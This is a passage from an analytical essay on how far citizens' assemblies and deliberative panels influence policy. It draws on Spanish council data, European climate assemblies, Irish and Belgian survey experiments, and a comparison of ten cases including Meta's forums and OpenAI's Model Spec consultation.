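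The forums are good for a company's image. After the 2022 poll, 79 per cent of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. In 2023, participants in all four countries were more positive about AI afterwards, which Broxmeyer listed as the first takeaway. The MediaPost commentary *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* suggested that the advertising industry could benefit from campaigns that teach consumers about the technology.

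The organisers reply that the deliberation is genuine. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that helped run the early forums, argues that they are feasible, allow informed discussion and produce "concrete and actionable recommendations". Outside advisers vetted the material, and some published results were awkward for the sponsors. In 2025, for example, only 47 per cent of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives, even after deliberating.

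This is a good answer to the suspicion that Meta rigged the discussions, but a much weaker answer to the charge that it ignores the results. BIT also has an interest in defending work that Meta sponsored. Stanford CDDRL argues for deliberation on the grounds that people affected by a policy should be able to discuss its contents and understand the reasons for it. To meet that higher standard, Meta would have to explain to the 2023 participants why it allowed romantic role-play after most of them had asked it not to.

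## Which features of a process predicted its influence?

Whether an authority acts on public advice depends mostly on politics: what a proposal would cost, whether officials and governing politicians already want it, and whether a leader has committed to the result in advance. How well the organisers run the process matters less. The best statistical evidence comes from Spanish town councils, and the best evidence on causal influence from six European climate assemblies.

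### What Spanish councils did with 571 proposals

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from 39 public participation exercises in 25 Spanish municipalities between 2007 and 2011. Some of the exercises were participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a council's money. The rest were strategic plans, advisory councils and one-off consultations. One town's plan included finishing the restoration of its castle and setting up a centre for new businesses. This was not a sample of citizens' assemblies, so the results apply to assemblies only if authorities treat advice from them in much the same way.

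The researchers drew the exercises at random from groups that differed in region, town size, previous experience and type of process, and took up to 20 proposals from each exercise. In 2014 they used council records, press reports and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each proposal. Councils had fully implemented 36 per cent of the proposals, modified or partly implemented about half of the rest, and rejected or abandoned the others. Only four of the 39 exercises had all their proposals fully implemented, and only three had none.

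The researchers then estimated how twelve features of the proposal, the process and the municipality affected a proposal's chances, accounting for similarities between proposals from the same exercise. The following features made a clear difference.

| Feature | Chance of full implementation with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full support from both governing politicians and the officials responsible | 46% | 17% |
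| Money available from outside the council | 49% | 31% |
| High cost, compared with low | 24% | 49% |
| A challenge to existing practice | 26% | 42% |
| Facilitators, outside consultants and good information, compared with none of these | 45% | 24% |
| A participatory budget, compared with other processes | 51% | 30% |

Full internal support raises the odds of a better outcome about fivefold, and high cost cuts them to about a quarter of what they would be at no cost. These effects multiply in a model of this kind, so a free proposal that everyone in charge supports has about 22 times the odds of an otherwise similar expensive one that lacks full support.

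The features of individual proposals explained far more of the variation than the features of the process did, although the table makes a well-run process look nearly as useful as a low cost. By a rough calculation from the published results, adding the four proposal features improved the model's fit about seven times as much as then adding the process features. By one of two standard measures for comparing models, the version without process features is better. The municipality's size, wealth, experience of participation and whether it had a participation plan made no detectable difference.

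Internal support may have predicted influence less well than this finding suggests, because the researchers asked about support three to seven years after the event, and often asked the council's own staff. Someone whose council built a footpath may wrongly remember having supported it from the start.

These results also measure implementation rather than influence. Font and colleagues think many of the successful proposals would probably have gone ahead without the participants. The qualities that help a proposal succeed, such as fitting existing practice and pleasing officials, also make it less likely that the participants changed anything. Influence is more likely when a proposal succeeded without full internal support, and councils fully implemented about one in six of the proposals that lacked such support.

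### How far to trust the OECD's success rates

The Spanish results also suggest that the OECD's implementation figures are too favourable. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports that about four in ten mini-publics in the OECD's data had all their recommendations implemented, compared with about one in ten exercises in Spain.

Part of the gap may arise because the Spanish exercises produced an average of 53 proposals, and it is harder to carry out everything on a long list. But the OECD had no data for 234 of its 289 exercises, and those probably include many of the less successful ones. The OECD reported that authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of the exercises it had data for. Across all 289, the share could be anywhere from 15 per cent, if none of the missing exercises reached that mark, to 96 per cent, if all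 of them did. The real figure is presumably somewhere between these extremes.

The Spanish researchers reduced this problem by choosing exercises before they knew what had become of the proposals. Some of the problem remained, because they could choose only from exercises that had left a trace online or in a survey of councils, and the worst-organised ones probably left none.

### Six climate assemblies

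Pfeffer and co-authors looked for causal influence by applying the method they had used in Berlin to 488 recommendations from Berlin's climate assembly and the national climate assemblies of Austria, France, Germany, Scotland and the UK. They used more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys.

Two thirds of the recommendations (328) were more ambitious than existing policy, and 132 were about equally ambitious. Only one was clearly weaker, a German recommendation against capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The researchers could not judge the rest. They suspect the assemblies' instructions partly explain why so many recommendations were ambitious, because people who are asked for solutions to climate change are unlikely to suggest doing less. Finland's assembly, whose members assessed the government's proposals instead of writing their own, was reportedly less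 ambitious.

Ambition did not lead to influence. Only 51 recommendations, about 10 per cent, changed a decision, and 48 of those were French. Berlin had two, not counting two effects that also had other causes. Austria had one, and Germany, Scotland and the UK had none. Outside France, three of roughly 340 recommendations changed a decision. The evidence was too uncertain to classify another 13 per cent of the total.

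Most of the influential recommendations added substance or momentum to something the government was already planning. Eight introduced an idea that policy makers had not discussed, and seven helped to break a deadlock. One of the most important recommendations concerned building on farmland and natural land. The resulting French law aims first to halve the rate at which such land is lost, and then to end its net loss by 2050. One expert said the convention's proposal had strengthened the government against mayors and businesses, and another said it had moved the debate forward by ten years. An expert also recalled that the environment ministry had won arguments with the economy ministry that it would probably have lost without the convention.

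Pfeffer and co-authors attribute the French result to political leadership. President Macron had promised to pass on the proposals "without filter", and then told the government to draft a law from them. His promise also attracted journalists, campaigners and opposition parties, who criticised the government each time it weakened a proposal. In Berlin, by contrast, officials were already revising a programme and treated the assembly's recommendations as additions to it.

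Money and careful design do not explain why some of the other assemblies had more influence than others. Austria's cost €2 million and changed one decision, while Berlin's cost €450,000 and changed two. The researchers considered Scotland's procedure advanced, but none of its recommendations had a demonstrable effect.

Even in France, about two thirds of the recommendations had no demonstrable influence. Interviewees most often blamed opposition from interest groups, ministries and members of parliament. One said the outcome "solely depended on whether the opposition was sufficiently violent and strong enough". Others said some proposals were vague, conflicted with EU law or repeated existing policy. Some thought assembly members had heard too little from business, which made it easier for opponents to argue that the assembly had overlooked the costs. The president's promise got the proposals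 considered, but they faced the same obstacles that had blocked proposals in Spain.

The explanation is plausible, but it depends on one exceptional country, France. An earlier summary of the research, Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, lists several conditions that reinforced each other there, including the promise, the task of drafting legislation, high public expectations and repeated follow-up meetings. Because these conditions occurred together, nobody can say how much the promise would have achieved alone.

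The French count is also somewhat circular. When the researchers judged whether a recommendation had influenced a decision, they counted it as evidence of influence that the government had written a law from the convention's proposals. That was reasonable, but the same fact then became part of the explanation for the convention's influence.

### Matching the design to the politics

If political leaders matter this much, the best design for an assembly may depend on what they want from it. Pfeffer and Newig argue this in *Political embedding of climate assemblies*. They think organisers should first work out how ministers, opposition parties and interest groups are likely to use an assembly, then choose its commissioner, participants and publicity accordingly. They illustrate this with four imaginary situations.

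| Political situation | Who should commission the assembly | Whom to involve | Is wide publicity useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government wants to act but fears a backlash | The responsible ministry | Groups that might mobilise against the policy | Unclear |
| A ministry is caught between business and environmental groups | The responsible ministry | Both sides | Not necessary |
| Coalition parties are deadlocked | Several ministries together, or a body above them | Politicians from the opposing parties | Unclear |
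| The government does not want to act | The opposition, citizens or an automatic rule | Less important | Necessary |

General advice can fail because a feature such as publicity can have different effects in different political situations. When a government is doing nothing, an assembly that nobody hears about puts no pressure on it. But if two coalition parties are deadlocked, attention may make it harder for either to give way in public. If the government fears protests, publicity could win people over or alert opponents who hadn't noticed the plan.

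Austria's assembly fits the advice for deadlocked coalitions. The Conservatives and Greens in the government both supported it at first, but it soon came to look like a Green project, and the Conservatives called it unrepresentative. Joint ownership might have made that criticism harder to make, though a party that doesn't want a compromise can find other objections.

The four situations are a thought experiment, so they produce hypotheses rather than findings. The argument also assumes that assemblies will recommend stronger climate policy and that this is desirable. A government that wanted an honest answer to an open question might, for example, give less weight to what its potential opponents could disrupt.

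Many scholars of deliberation distrust politicians who try to use an assembly for their own ends. Pfeffer and Newig reply that if no politician wants to use an assembly, politicians probably think it is irrelevant. They distinguish ordinary political use from manipulation, in which someone steers the discussion or its result to an illegitimate degree. Berlin's climate minister, for example, hoped the assembly would pressure coalition partners, but there is no sign that the minister manipulated it.

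In practice, the line is harder to draw when policy makers take part. Their involvement has advantages. Assembly members need to know what the government already does, or they will recommend things it is already doing. In the six-assembly study, 43 per cent of the cases without influence involved recommendations that added little to existing or planned policy. Politicians who have heard the discussion also find it harder to say later that the citizens overlooked an important argument.

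Members may defer to the people who know most about the policy, or outsiders may suspect that they did. A minister who helps choose the question and the experts can rule out unwelcome answers before the first meeting. In South Australia, government publicity that seemed to promote the waste plan was enough to make jurors suspicious.

One possible compromise is to let officials explain current policy and answer questions, but give an independent team control of the experts and keep officials out of the drafting. Members would then know which ideas were new without having to please officials. Pfeffer describes a similar trade-off in setting the agenda, where a narrow question makes the answer easier to adopt but leaves less room for ideas that challenge the government's assumptions.

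### Does ignoring a panel cost a government anything?

Politicians have more reason to act on a panel's advice if the public would punish them for ignoring it. Two survey experiments tested this and reached different conclusions.

In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) registered their hypotheses in advance and then asked 1,309 Irish citizens to read about an imaginary decision on a basic income of €200 a week. The decision always went against the respondent's own view, because people who get what they want seldom object to the procedure. A third of respondents read that no panel had been involved, a third that a panel had agreed with them and been overruled, and a third that a panel had disagreed with them and been followed. Parliament made the final decision in half of the stories, and voters made it by referendum in the other half.

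Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision on scales from 0 to 10.

| Change in the average rating | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| A panel whose advice was followed, compared with no panel | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| A panel whose advice was overruled, compared with no panel | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| A referendum, compared with a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

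Overruling the panel removed much of the benefit, and the small remaining effect on acceptance could easily be due to chance. But overruling it did no measurable harm, even though these respondents had just learned that the panel agreed with them. Whether politicians or voters overruled the panel made no clear difference. The benefits of involving citizens appeared mostly among respondents who had little trust in politicians.

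In Belgium, Van Dijk and Lefevere gave 3,102 people a story about transport policy in which the government adopted all, some or none of a panel's recommendations. When it adopted none, respondents thought less of the government, the process and the result than when it had not consulted a panel at all. The Irish study measured only fairness and acceptance, so it could have missed damage to the government's reputation. Irish respondents were also unusually familiar with assemblies, and some recommendations from earlier Irish assemblies had led to no change, so they may have expected less.

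In both experiments, all participants read what had happened to the advice. Most voters never learn that much about a real panel, so a government can often shelve a report without losing support. France was different because the president had made the promise so publicly. Pfeffer argues that criticism of the government for ignoring the convention increased the convention's influence but also convinced the public that the convention had failed.

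### Ten technology cases compared

The next table compares ten cases on six possible predictors. The cases run roughly from the strongest evidence of substantial influence to the weakest.

"Promise" means a commitment to adopt the result or put it forward for a decision, not just to listen. "Cross-party support" means rival parties backed acting on the result. A reply counts as required if a law required one or the commissioner had committed to giving one. Several of these codes are judgement calls.

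| Case | Commissioner could decide | Decision pending | Prior promise | Narrow question | Cross-party support | Reply required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, two reactors, 2017 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Government finished reactors it had planned to cancel |
| France, climate, 2019–20 | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | 48 proposals changed decisions |
| South Australia, nuclear waste, 2016 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Jury probably helped to end the plan |
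| Ireland, climate, 2017 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Led to a parliamentary committee that outlined a climate law |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Not applicable | No | Company clarified one rule but did not adopt two larger requests |
| France, nuclear waste, 2013–14 | No | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Pilot phase became law, but experts had also wanted it |
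| Berlin, climate, 2022 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | 4 of 47 recommendations had some influence |
| Taiwan, AI and false information, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear | A similar law followed, but the minister had already planned its main measure |
| Scotland, climate, 2020–21 | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No changed decision found |
| UK, embryo editing, 2022 | No | No | No | Yes | Unclear | No | No documented change in policy |

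A leader's prior promise to act on the result fits the outcomes best. Only Moon in South Korea and Macron in France made a full promise, and they commissioned the two most influential exercises. A commissioner with the power to decide also seems to help, since the embryo-editing jury had nobody to act on its advice.

Requiring an authority to reply to recommendations predicts very little about whether they will influence its decisions. The Scottish Government had to reply, but researchers found no decision that the assembly changed, while OpenAI changed a rule without being required to reply. A government can answer every recommendation by describing what it already does. The requirement may still be useful, because a written reply makes it easier for outsiders to see what the authority ignored.

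### The cases that don't fit

The Berlin process had less influence than one would expect from a pending decision, a minister's promise to comply or explain, and a duty to reply. But a pending decision can also limit a panel's influence, because officials have usually written much of the policy by the time the panel reports, as they had in Taiwan. France had no climate bill waiting when its convention began, so the members' proposals became the starting point for one. A panel probably has the best chance of influencing policy when a government has to decide something soon but hasn't yet settled on an answer.

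South Australia's jury probably helped to end a project worth billions, even though no one had promised to act on its verdict and there was no agreement between the parties. Where several parties must agree before anything can go ahead, as they had to there, a panel that opposes a project needs to convince only one of them, while a panel that proposes something new has to convince them all.

This may also explain why the six-assembly study found no recommendation that had stopped a government plan. Those assemblies had to suggest climate policies, whereas the South Australian jury had to judge a specific plan and could reject it.

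The embryo-editing jury showed that a narrow question doesn't guarantee influence either, and a process with a broad question can still be influential. Ireland's assembly had to consider all of climate policy, but a parliamentary committee took up its report. The committee partly served the same purpose as the president's promise in France, by forcing people with power to spend time on the proposals.

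The French nuclear waste panel got its main request even though the body that commissioned it had no power to decide, but the state's own experts had wanted much the same thing. OpenAI, which could have adopted every request at once, accepted the one that fitted its existing principles. Both cases fit the Spanish results, in which authorities most readily accepted changes that cost little and that their own staff already found sensible.

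### What so few cases can't settle

Six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways, and ten cases cover at most ten of those combinations. South Korea had five of the six features, so its result can't show which of the five mattered. Comparing it with France suggests that neither a pending decision nor a narrow question is essential, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

The pattern for promises is also weaker evidence than it looks. If promises had no effect, the two cases with them would still rank first and second by chance one time in 45, and the chance of finding at least one pattern this neat among six features is a good deal higher. The one-in-45 figure would be fairly strong evidence if someone had predicted the pattern beforehand and ranked the cases without knowing which had promises. The ranking is also uncertain because it compares very different outcomes, such as a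 pair of reactors and a sentence in a company's rulebook.

The ten cases are not typical either. According to People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, organisers worldwide have held well over 700 assemblies since 2004. Researchers and journalists write more about exercises that caused an argument or seemed to succeed, so a local panel whose report nobody acted on is unlikely to appear in any comparison.

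The hardest problem is that governments choose what to ask. Pfeffer and Newig point out that a coalition is unlikely to set up a joint assembly if one of its parties expects to lose by it. Panels therefore seldom consider issues on which a powerful party has made up its mind. They more often consider issues on which the government is divided, wants public backing or would accept either answer. In *Citizen participation in climate politics* (2026), a survey of European cities and regions, only 9.4 per cent of respondents said that officials developed climate policy with input from stakeholders, including citizens. The authorities that do consult may already be more open to advice.

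This selection distorts the comparison. When a government consults people about something it already wants to do, the result will often match later policy, but the panel has little to change, so the rate of congruence rises and the rate of causal influence falls. The selection also makes promises look more powerful than they are, because leaders are more willing to promise to follow a result when they could tolerate either answer. Moon had already retreated from cancelling the reactors when he promised to respect the vote. Macron needed a new approach to climate policy after the yellow vest protests. A minister with a firm plan and no such difficulty might well break the same promise.

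Comparing proposals from the same exercise, as the Spanish study did, avoids some of this because they all went to the same council. But it can't show what would have happened to subjects that councils never opened to the public. To find out, someone other than the government would have to choose some of the topics. Pfeffer and Newig suggest letting the opposition or a citizens' petition start an assembly, or having a deadlock trigger one automatically. They propose this to get assemblies onto subjects that governments avoid, but it would also give researchers a fairer sample. A council could go further by listing its undecided questions and drawing lots to choose which go to a panel.
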